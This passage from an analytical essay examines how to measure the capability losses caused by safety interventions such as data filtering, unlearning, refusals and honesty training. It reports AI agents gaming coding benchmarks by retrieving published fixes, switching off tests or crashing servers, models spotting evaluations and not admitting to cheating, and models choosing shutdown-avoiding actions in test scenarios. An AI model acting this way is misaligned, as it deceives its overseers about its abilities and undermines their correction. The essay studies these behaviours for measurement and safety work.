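This could have missed a collateral loss in several ways. The most important is that the target loss was small. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance on WMDP, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. A filter that barely affects its target will probably do little harm to nearby capabilities, so the result doesn't show that a filter strong enough to make a model safe would cause as little collateral loss. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology lost the most when they filtered too aggressively.

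They also chose the filter and the threshold after seeing results on the same kinds of tests. When results are noisy, the threshold that looks best probably scored well partly by luck, so a fresh training run at that threshold would give a fairer estimate. The adjacent test also has no questions aimed at fields close to nuclear and radiological weapons, such as reactor engineering or radiotherapy.

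For prose and code, they reported the relative change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A 1% rise in perplexity would lower their score only from 1 to 0.99, but it would amount to a compute penalty of about 5% for a model with a loss of 2 and a scaling steepness of 0.1.

Adjacent tests are more informative when they cover a range of distances from the target. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built such a test for unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after training. For one target, a set of 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, they wrote questions at 16 levels of distance, from other facts about the same space shuttle, through the *Columbia* disaster, to unrelated accidents and missions. They also asked about things that merely share a word with the target, such as the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

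With an existing set of training examples, a common unlearning method called NPO lowered general knowledge only from 86% to 85%. But the score on the closest questions fell from 44% to 16%, and on the next five levels from 36% to about 21%. All six methods tested brought the closest level down to 16% or less. Someone who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that NPO caused almost no loss of capability.

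### The decision to remove and the method of removing

Even a perfect filter would probably cause some collateral loss, because the medical text it removes also teaches a model some cell biology and chemistry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain substantially affects abilities in another.

Some of the collateral loss comes from the decision to remove a subject, and the rest comes from an imprecise method. A developer can separate the two by comparing three models with the same compute budget: an untreated model, a model trained on data from which a perfect filter removed exactly the target text, and the model actually trained. On a test of an adjacent subject, the difference between the untreated and perfectly filtered models is the loss due to the decision, and any further difference between the perfectly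 filtered and actual models is due to the method.

Suppose each model has a budget of 100 units of compute, and the untreated line reaches the perfectly filtered model's loss at 90 units and the actual model's loss at 72. The decision then has a penalty of 10%. The method reduces the remaining 90 units to 72, which is a penalty of 20%. The total penalty is 28% rather than 30% because the retained shares multiply (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72).

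The loss from deciding to remove a subject and the loss from the filtering method are both collateral, and both should be counted. The loss from the decision is collateral even though the developer could foresee it and couldn't avoid it, because nobody wanted the model to be worse at cell biology. A developer choosing between filters needs only the loss from the method, because the loss from the decision is the same for all of them, but needs the total when deciding whether to remove the subject at all. Better engineering can reduce the loss from the method, but the loss from the decision falls only if the developer narrows the target or finds other text that teaches the same adjacent skills.

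Nobody has a perfect filter for real text, but researchers can build one in an artificial setting. Shilov and colleagues made the Spanish half of their bilingual stories by machine translation, so they knew exactly which stories were Spanish and an ordinary filter could remove them all. Their masking method had a higher loss on English than filtering did, and because the labels were perfect, that difference is due to the method rather than to the decision to remove Spanish. But stories in two languages probably share less than biology and medicine do, so this result is little help in estimating how much the decision to remove a capability harms others in the cases that matter.

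With real text, we can at least compare methods that remove the same amount of the target capability. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever a document filter and a token filter produced the same loss on medicine, the target, the document filter produced a higher loss on biology. The extra biology loss comes from the document filter being cruder. It is a minimum estimate of that filter's unintended damage, because the token filter also makes mistakes.

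Comparing methods at the same target loss is important. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the compute penalties were 7% for the weak filter and 38% for masking, which implies that masking loses a further third of the compute left after weak filtering (0.62 / 0.93 = 0.67). But masking also removed more biology, so some of that third may be due to the more thorough removal.

Another approach would be to make a filter worse on purpose and extrapolate backwards. Rathi and Radford randomly switched some of their classifier's labels and measured how much less effective the filter became on medicine. Plotting the loss on biology against the error rate in the same way, then extending the curve to zero errors, would give an estimate for a perfect filter. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so the curve would have to extend well beyond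 the data, and the reference labels also contain errors.

There is some evidence that most of the damage can come from how the unlearning is done. Peleg and colleagues kept the target and the unlearning method the same and changed only the training examples, adding many that were close to the target but that the model should remember. The unedited model correctly answered 51.1% of the questions about retained knowledge. A method called GradDiff reduced this to 23.8% with the old examples but only to 45.2% with the new ones, and the model forgot the target slightly better with the new ones. More than three quarters of the original damage was therefore avoidable. The new examples didn't help every method, and one called NPO did slightly worse with them.

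Imprecision can do even more damage when an intervention is stronger than deleting text. *DETER* (2026) describes training that pushes a model away from medical text instead of just withholding it. If a classifier wrongly labels a useful page as medical, a filter loses only that page, but this training could also impair what the model has learned from similar pages.

Running the filter also uses compute, which counts toward the method's total. O'Brien and colleagues put the filter's compute at 0.83% of training compute for the version that used the most. About half of that went to generating example documents for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once, so the share should be smaller in a larger training run.

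### Credit for replacement text

Shilov and colleagues found a gain in general knowledge after filtering, and the text that replaced the filtered data probably explains part of it. Whether to credit such gains to the intervention depends on whether the untreated model could have had them too.

The removal lets the model train on more of the same ordinary text. An untreated model would need a larger budget to train on that extra text, so the gain should count.

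In the final training stage of the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with ones that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. This is a sensible way to protect the model's knowledge of biology, and a developer should probably do it. But the unfiltered model might also have improved if it had been trained on these documents in place of some random web pages. Chen and colleagues filled the gaps from a larger pool of text, and if the extra documents were better than average, they might have improved the unfiltered model too.

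For a fair comparison, train the untreated model on the same replacement text, deleting ordinary documents at random to make room. Any gain that appears in both models comes from the better text and shouldn't reduce the compute loss attributed to the filter. A developer who has only the standard untreated model can still report the combined effect of removal and replacement, as long as it is labeled that way. This is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to release the filtered model, but it can hide the losses from a bad filter if the replacement text is good enough.

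Even legitimate credit for a gain shouldn't hide losses elsewhere. If extra history articles raise general knowledge by 10%, the model is still no better at medicine, so the developer should report the gain and the adjacent loss on separate lines.

The credit also depends on having spare text. A developer who already trains on everything available can only repeat some of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filtering for quality rather than safety, and shows that when data is scarce, a language model can do best with no filter. It also cites earlier work in which the returns from repeating text diminished after about four passes. O'Brien and colleagues were far from that limit. They deleted 8.42% of documents from the main text, and replacing them takes only about 1.09 passes through the rest if the documents are of similar length. Replacement text will probably recover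 less of the loss for a developer who removes a much larger share or already repeats the corpus several times.

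## How should knowledge that is both hazardous and useful be counted?

Leaving intended losses out of the price is straightforward if a developer can sort questions into ones the model should fail and ones it should still answer, but in some fields this sorting is very hard. Knowing which mutations help a virus enter human cells can help a virologist design a vaccine or judge whether a strain found in birds is becoming dangerous to people, but it could also help someone make a virus more infectious. Researchers call such knowledge dual-use.

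Computer security has the same problem. Somebody has to find a flaw in a program before anyone can fix it, and an attacker starts with the same search. Even an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, can help defenders show that the flaw is serious. Other skills, such as writing malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, have fewer innocent uses. Draft Chinese export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

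### Four ways to count the loss

Suppose a filter for dangerous biology causes a compute penalty of 60% in virology and 5% in everything else, and virology has a tenth of the weight in the developer's tests. With a simple weighted average, which is only one way to combine penalties, the price depends on the rule for virology:

| How the virology loss counts | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
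| Fully | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% | 10.5% |
| Not at all | 5% | 5% |
| In proportion to legitimate use (here 70%) | (0.07 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%) / 0.97 | 9.0% |
| Separately: virologists (80% of their use is virology) | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% | 49% |
| Separately: other users (1% of their use is virology) | 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5% | 5.6% |

The argument for counting the full loss is that vaccine researchers have lost a useful tool, whatever the developer's reasons. The developer reports the safety benefit separately, and counting everything means nobody has to decide which parts of virology are legitimate. But some of the test questions may be about making viruses more transmissible, so the full count would include some losses the developer intended.

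Not counting the loss at all avoids this, and it is easy to apply if the developer defined the target before training. But it gives developers no reason to filter carefully. A more precise filter might remove the dangerous material just as well with a virology penalty of only 20%. Under full counting, its price would be 6.5%, compared with 10.5% for the cruder filter. If virology doesn't count, both filters have a price of 5%, and the developer might as well use the cruder one.

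Proportional counting sounds like a sensible compromise, but it isn't obvious what the proportion should measure. If it is the share of users who mean no harm, it could easily be 9,999 in 10,000, and the rule is then almost the same as full counting. The rare malicious user matters because of the damage one person could do, which belongs in the estimate of the safety benefit. The proportion could instead be the share of test questions that legitimate work requires, as with the 70% in the table. But if the developer can identify those questions, it would be better to measure the penalty on them directly. A good filter should do most of its damage to the other 30%, so applying the average virology loss to legitimate work would overstate the harm. (How much the legitimate uses are worth commercially is a separate question.)

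Reporting a separate figure for each group shows the 49% penalty for virologists, which any single average would hide. But it requires data on how each group uses the model, and enough specialised questions to measure small groups reliably. The choice of groups also matters, because a developer could hide this penalty by reporting on "scientists" instead of virologists.

The best default is probably to count in full the questions that legitimate work requires, leave out those whose answers are mainly useful for causing harm, and report the effect on specialists separately. If some questions are still disputed, the developer can calculate the price with and without them and publish both figures. If the intervention is worth having at either price, nobody needs to settle the dispute.

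### Whether the loss stays inside the excluded field

Even a developer who excludes a whole field has to check for damage elsewhere. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, removing knowledge by unlearning unavoidably causes some damage elsewhere.

The proof uses one score for the target knowledge and another for held-out knowledge, which the model should keep. Each score could be, for example, the average log-probability that the model gives to correct answers. The target counts as forgotten when its score falls by at least γ. The retention cost is how far the held-out score falls.

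If the model learned the target during fine-tuning (extra training after the main run), the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. The retention cost relative to that earlier model is zero, although the developer also loses anything useful that the fine-tuning taught. Knowledge from the main training run has no such earlier version to go back to, and for this case the proof needs three assumptions:

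- **Limited sensitivity.** Moving the weights by a distance *d* changes the target score by at most *Kd*. Forgetting therefore requires a move of at least γ/*K*.
- **Little room for improvement.** The original model is already close to its best on held-out knowledge. Even in the most favourable direction, a small change improves the held-out score by at most ε₀ per unit of distance.
- **A growing penalty.** After any move of distance *d*, the held-out score is at least μ*d*²/2 lower than the slope at the starting point would predict. This represents the idea that the target is entangled with other knowledge.

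Together, the last two assumptions imply that a move of distance *d* costs at least μ*d*²/2 − ε₀*d*. For short moves this can be negative, so the proof also requires ε₀ to be less than μγ/(2*K*), which ensures that forgetting takes a move long enough for the penalty to dominate. The shortest possible move, γ/*K*, then gives the lower bound:

retention cost ≥ μγ²/(2*K*²) − ε₀γ/*K* > 0

With invented values of *K* = 2, μ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the retention cost is at least 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Doubling the desired forgetting (γ = 2) raises the minimum retention cost to 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, six times as high.

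The proof depends mostly on the growing penalty, an assumption that Chew and colleagues themselves call strong. It requires every change to the weights to carry a penalty, including changes that have nothing to do with the target. This is hard to satisfy literally. In a Transformer, for instance, scaling up one matrix in an attention head and scaling down the next by the same factor leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The proof needs the assumption only for changes that make the model forget the target. This weaker version is more plausible, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

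Their experiments are suggestive but don't test the bound directly. They tried nine unlearning methods on two models that answer questions about pictures of people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. On one model, the method GADiff reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the targets from 75% to 4%. Accuracy on subjects the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 72% to 48%, but on fill-in-the-blank questions about pictures of the retained subjects, it rose from 40% to 55%. GADiff also trains on examples of retained subjects, so the model may simply have learned the answer format. Either way, the second assumption requires the original model to be close to its best, and by that measure it wasn't.

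If the assumptions hold, the price of unlearning is above zero even if a developer excludes the target loss, because the retention cost is a loss of other knowledge. The minimum retention cost also rises as forgetting becomes more thorough. The bound doesn't give an actual price, because nobody has measured its constants for a real model and it measures the cost in score rather than compute. It also doesn't cover filtering, where the model never learns the target. If the developer has put all of virology in the target, the loss of ordinary virology comes on top of the retention cost, so the bound doesn't justify excluding that loss.

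### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had to deal with dual-use knowledge when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and Moonshot cannot recall it. Moonshot made it by training the earlier Kimi K3 much further, and the model got steadily better at hacking as this training grew. According to Moonshot's explanation, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), this happened because some of the general training data contained security material and the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) included security tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

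It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports success rates of 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, 81% for the released model and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

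The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Without the cuts, it would also have beaten another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

If Moonshot's target was the ability to write exploits, the 9.5-point drop was intended. But the model might also have lost some general understanding of how programs fail, which defenders need too. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. By that argument, any loss of defensive skill is an unintended side effect and should count against the intervention. The comparison Maier describes covers only the exploit test, where the model gets a hint, so it doesn't show whether the cuts made the model worse at finding flaws unaided or at fixing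 them.

The effect on ordinary programming is also uncertain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the new model scored 61.2%, up from Kimi K3's 55.95%. But Kimi K3 had much less training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts. That would take a model with the same training as K3.1 Pro except for the cuts. If such a model scored 63.2% on the long tasks, the cuts would have lowered the score by 2 points, even though K3.1 Pro scored about 5 points higher than Kimi K3.

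Moonshot apparently has such a twin, or something close to one, since it ran the exploit test on a version without the cuts. It could run the coding and defensive tests on that version too. It might also be able to estimate a compute penalty, because it tracked how hacking ability rose during the extra training. The point at which the version without the cuts first reached 81% would show how much of that training the cuts cancelled out. The same calculation for coding would give the collateral penalty, though only as a share of the extra training, not of the model's total compute.

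### Refusals and lost ability

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer, since most benchmarks mark a refusal as wrong even if the model has the knowledge and the question is harmless. Refusals probably explain little of the Kimi result. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests by British and American government evaluators in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. K3.1 Pro's lower score therefore more likely reflects lost ability, unless Moonshot also trained the new model to refuse more.

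For models that do refuse, the developer should separate the two kinds of loss. Suppose an untreated model and a treated model each get the same 1,000 harmless virology questions, and the treated model refuses 100 of them:

| | Untreated model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 questions that the treated model answered | 639 (71%) | 621 (69%) |
| Correct on the 100 questions that it refused | 61 (61%) | 0 |
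| Correct on all 1,000 questions | 700 (70%) | 621 (62.1%) |

The total loss is 7.9 points, of which 6.1 come from refusals. The remaining 18 wrong answers are better evidence of lost ability, and amount to 2 points on the 900 questions that both models answered. The models should be compared on the same questions. Comparing the treated model's 69% on those 900 questions with the untreated model's 70% on all 1,000 would make the loss look like only 1 point, because the refused questions were harder than average.

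This matters a lot when converting the loss into compute. If each doubling of training compute adds 4 points, a loss of 7.9 points is a compute penalty of about 75%, while a loss of 2 points is a penalty of about 29%. The higher figure is misleading, as it would be if formatting errors had caused the loss, because a small change to the refusal rules might remove much of the loss without extra compute. So the developer should publish the overall score, the score on questions that both models answered, and the refusal rate, but convert only the loss on answered questions into compute.

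The table still doesn't show what the treated model knows about the 100 refused questions. If a separate safety system blocks them, the developer can rerun the test with that system switched off. If the refusals come from the model's own training, one option is to make the questions multiple-choice and compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer, without asking it to write anything.

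Unlearning can blur the distinction further, because some methods teach the model to refuse. Peleg and colleagues prefer this, since other methods can leave a model that answers questions about the target with gibberish or harmful falsehoods. Even a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. After unlearning with a method called RMU and the older set of training examples, the model could give only 4% of the *Challenger* facts when asked directly, down from 92%. But when Peleg and colleagues supplied each fact and asked which event it belonged to, the model was right every time. A developer who tests retained knowledge with only one phrasing could likewise overstate a collateral loss.

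Data on refusals in real use is harder to interpret than benchmark results. In June 2026, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions where triggering was correct, so the share with a mistaken trigger should be lower.

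But the average could hide a high rate for specialists. If 2% of all sessions involve legitimate security or biology work and the safeguards interrupt half of them, that adds only one percentage point to the overall rate, even though the safeguards would be a serious obstacle for those users. Answers from a fallback model also need their own category in the results, because the user gets an answer, but not from the model being tested.

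### Restricted and general versions of one model

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can give some users access to its dual-use abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

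Mythos is a convenient baseline for Fable because the two share an underlying model. Apart from ordinary noise, a difference between their scores on a harmless test should come from the safeguards. That difference may not reflect all the safeguards, since the earlier Mythos 5 had them lifted only in some areas. It also doesn't measure how much any alignment training shared by both versions lowered their scores.

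Suppose the restricted version scores 80% on a test of defensive security. The general version passes 30% of the questions to a weaker model that scores 60%. If those questions are no harder than the rest, the general version's score is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. The safeguards lower the score by 6 points for users of the general version, but none of this drop comes from lost training, so the developer should report it as reduced access rather than as a compute penalty.

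The loss to defenders also depends on who gets approved. If half of them have the restricted version, that half loses nothing beyond the trouble of applying and the other half loses 6 points, so the average loss of 3 points describes neither group. Students and volunteers who maintain free software might find it harder to get approval than a large security company, so a developer should publish the two losses separately, along with the share of applicants it accepts. This arrangement is much riskier with open weights, because a single leak would make the restricted version available to everyone.

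Calculating such a loss for Fable 5.2 requires results for both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the single system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that covers both, but Anthropic may not have published every test result for each. The outside capability report listed in the review, by the evaluator METR, concerns Mythos 5.2. A Mythos score alone indicates what the underlying model can do but not what most users get. If only Fable was tested, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a safeguard intervened.

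## Which losses are intended when the aim is honesty or less scheming?

An AI model is scheming if it hides its real aims to gain power or avoid correction. For example, it might behave well whenever people seem to be watching so that nobody retrains it. Developers may train against scheming or against plainer dishonesty, such as claiming to have run a check that never happened. Rathi and Radford, who wanted to remove a subject, could list the medical topics they wanted a model to fail. Developers who want an honest model have no such list, because honesty concerns how a model uses its knowledge and doesn't require it to know less.

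Few losses can count as intended, because the abilities that scheming depends on, such as planning several steps ahead and predicting how people will react, are also needed for ordinary tasks like managing a project. If an intervention reduced scheming by making the model worse at planning, the planning loss would be collateral. The main candidates for intended losses are test points that the untreated model earned by cheating and, less clearly, some of its knowledge of how developers train and test models.

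Some evidence suggests that a model can become more honest without losing much ability. *K-Bench* (2026) graded AI agents on real requests from scientists and flagged between 6.4% and 68.2% of the assessments for overclaiming, depending on the model. Overclaiming didn't track overall quality. That comparison can't show what honesty training does to any one model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, using probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). Honesty rose, while scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original model's.

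### Scores earned by cheating

Many coding benchmarks give a model a software project with a known bug and run hidden tests on its fix. A model can pass by repairing the bug, but it might also pass by copying the published fix or switching off the tests. In an invented example, an untreated model scores 60%, with 8 of those points coming from exploiting the grader. Honesty training stops this, and the treated model scores 54%.

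| | Untreated model | Treated model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| Score without cheated passes | 52% | 54% | +2 points |

If each doubling of training compute adds 4 points, the compute penalty is 65% using the raw scores and −41%, a gain, using the corrected scores.

Measurements of this inflation range from negligible to very large. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found that successful cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. The highest figure came from a security test in which models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

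The effect is much larger for some recent models. Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, tested models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs from public projects. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting scored 87.1%, but only 73.0% when Jain removed the project's history and restricted internet access. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

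Correcting a score by subtracting the cheated passes assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) provide data to check this in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and used a panel of AI judges to identify shortcuts. They then reran the tasks with an added instruction to work only from the project provided. The table shows their results alongside Jain's for Opus 4.8, where an AI auditor found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix.

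| Model | Ordinary score | Passed with a shortcut (share of all runs) | Score after subtraction | Score when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | about 55% | about 32% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 23.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 17.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 44.9% | 73.4% |

Subtracting the points earned through shortcuts overcorrects badly. In the reruns by Ludwig and colleagues, all four models recovered roughly three quarters of those points by honest work, after allowing for the few shortcuts that remained, so they had mostly cheated on tasks they could solve anyway.

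This could again reverse the result in the invented example. If the untreated model could honestly earn back 6 of its 8 cheated points, its corrected score is 58% instead of 52%. The treated model's 54% is then a real loss of 4 points, or a compute penalty of 50%. The three-quarters figure comes from copied fixes, and I wouldn't expect it to hold for every kind of cheating, so a developer should measure the honest score instead of applying a standard correction.

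The safest way to do that is to rerun both models with the shortcuts blocked. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes one method, which replaces the project's history with a single starting snapshot, restores the original history only for scoring, and blocks the sites where the fix is public. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes patching benchmarks in a similar way and screening the runs for any remaining cheating, and it reports only the patched scores.

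Blocking internet access could also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, but this seems to matter little on these tasks. When told to work independently, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 75.3% with internet access and 75.0% without it.

The instruction alone is less dependable. In Ludwig and colleagues' tests with internet access, it cut the share of runs with an attempted shortcut from 61–90% to 10–14%. But in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, similar prompts didn't reliably reduce cheating, and judges classed the final solution as a cheat in 57.1% of their verdicts. A benchmark whose answers were never public avoids much of the problem. On DeepSWE, a set of original programming tasks, more than half of the ordinary runs included an attempted shortcut, but few attempts succeeded, and the instruction changed scores by between −5.6 and +4.7 points.

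Developers also have to decide what counts as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats a fix the model remembers from training as honest work, whereas Ludwig and colleagues count code written from such memories as a shortcut. Either rule is defensible, but the developer should choose one before training and apply it to both models, preferably with judges who don't know which model produced which run. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), AI judges were highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little.

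A correction measured on one model won't necessarily suit another. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The rate of cheating didn't rise or fall consistently with capability, and AISI thinks training methods matter a lot. Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much, since models often failed to acknowledge it.

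Models also cheat more on some tasks than on others. Gui gave eight models 20 tasks from large software projects, after removing the answers from the environment, and nearly all the models searched for them anyway. The attempts clustered on the hardest tasks. A model made more honest may therefore lose points mostly on those tasks, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of ability on difficult problems.

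In extreme cases, a capability estimate can depend mostly on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheated runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheated runs isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

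Lucky guesses create a milder version of the same problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain when they are unsure. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 70%. If it learns to abstain instead, it scores 60%, although it knows just as much. The developer can check for lost knowledge by asking the treated model for its best guess on the questions it skipped. If its total returns to 70%, it has lost none. If the total reaches only 66%, the other 4 points are probably a collateral loss.

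### Knowledge of AI training and testing

A model that recognises a test can behave better during the test than in real use, so a developer might want to reduce its knowledge of how tests work. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that models recognised a coding benchmark in 2% of trials for GPT-5.5 and 49% for Claude Fable 5. These signs tended to appear alongside searches for leaked answers.

Background knowledge probably contributes to this. In one of Gui's runs, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project as it stood before a fix and that the fix might still be in the files, so it searched for it. But models can also infer from the situation itself that they are in a test. Jain describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a bug reported in 2019 because the installed program was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and looked for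 the solution. Removing text about benchmarks might not have prevented that.

The same knowledge has ordinary uses. AI researchers need help with designing evaluations and finding faults in training runs, and users ask models what they are and how they work. A developer who removes some of it should therefore run separate tests:

- **Recognition of tests.** Show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and measure how well it tells them apart. A drop towards chance is the intended effect.
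- **AI research.** Test machine learning, evaluation design and the analysis of experiments. Any loss here is collateral, and the developer can convert it to compute in the usual way.
- **Self-description.** Check whether the model correctly explains that it is an AI, who made it, roughly how it learned, and where it is unreliable. A loss here is collateral too.

The benefit should be measured as the change in the model's ability to recognize evaluations rather than the number of facts it has forgotten, because a model could fail a quiz about AI evaluations and still notice that it is in one. Self-description should be tested separately because a model that knows too little about itself may give users false answers, which would defeat the purpose of an honesty intervention.

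### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried both removing text about AI and adding more of it. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, including stories in which it turns on its makers. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, in four versions:

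- an unfiltered model;
- a filtered model, for which they removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, 9.3% of the main training data in all, and repeated other text to fill the gap;
- a model with extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs choose harmful actions;
- a model with the same amount of synthetic text in which AIs face similar temptations and choose well.

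To measure alignment, they gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for goals such as avoiding shutdown. They wrote synthetic documents for only some of the scenarios and used the rest to test whether the effect carried over.

| Model | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
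| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked far better than filtering, and the advantage lasted through further training as a chat assistant. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the final model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The test used simple two-option questions, so it shows what a model tends to choose when asked rather than what it would do as an agent.

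Tice and colleagues then compared capabilities on seven benchmarks. They also tested two more models that received the good examples late, either during roughly the last tenth of training or in a short extra stage at the end.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Filtered | Good examples throughout | Good examples late | Good examples at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 53% | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
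| ARC Easy (school science) | 85% | 83% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35% | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66% | 65% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 48% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

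The paper describes the 2 to 4 point fall in the average as a minimal safety tax. Some individual losses look more serious. PIQA has two options per question, so guessing scores 50%, and the model trained with good examples throughout fell from 16 points above chance to 5. Adding the examples later protected science and mathematics scores but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points.

Even on the average score, the compute penalty might be large. The largest fall, calculated from the individual scores, is about 4.6 points. If doubling the training compute raised the average by 3 points, a 4.6-point fall would be a compute penalty of about 65%, and a 2-point fall would be about 37%. Nobody has measured how much doubling compute raises the average for these models, so neither percentage is an estimate of the actual penalty.

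The purpose was to change how the model behaves, so none of this loss in science performance was intended. Some of it may have other causes. Tice and colleagues point out that the original web data's creators had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. The order of the training data also changed in one version, and their budget allowed only one run of each version. The model with harmful examples would be a useful control because it received the same amount of synthetic text, but it is missing from the main capability results. If it lost as much, the message of the documents was probably not the cause.

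The seven benchmarks also omit programming, long documents, long tasks, tool use, creative writing and languages other than English. Most of these were beyond models of this size, but a developer of a larger model would need to test them. Some omissions matter particularly for this intervention, because a model that has read millions of invented documents about well-behaved AIs might be too optimistic when a user asks how an AI system could fail, or might write unconvincing fiction about a dangerous one. For the filtered model, the obvious thing to test is knowledge of AI, which these benchmarks barely cover.

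### Losses that a developer calls intended afterwards

A developer who sees that training has weakened an ability could claim afterwards that the loss was intended. That claim would be implausible for the PIQA result, since a safer model has no reason to be worse at improvising with household objects. It is more tempting for skills such as negotiation, persuasion or computer security, where a developer could describe almost any loss as a reduction in scheming. Naming the intended loss before training, as one would when removing a subject from a model's knowledge, prevents only some of this. The developer should also be able to show that users of an honest model wouldn't want the ability back.

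| Loss | Named before training? | Would users want it back? | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing by switching off the tests | Yes | No | Intended |
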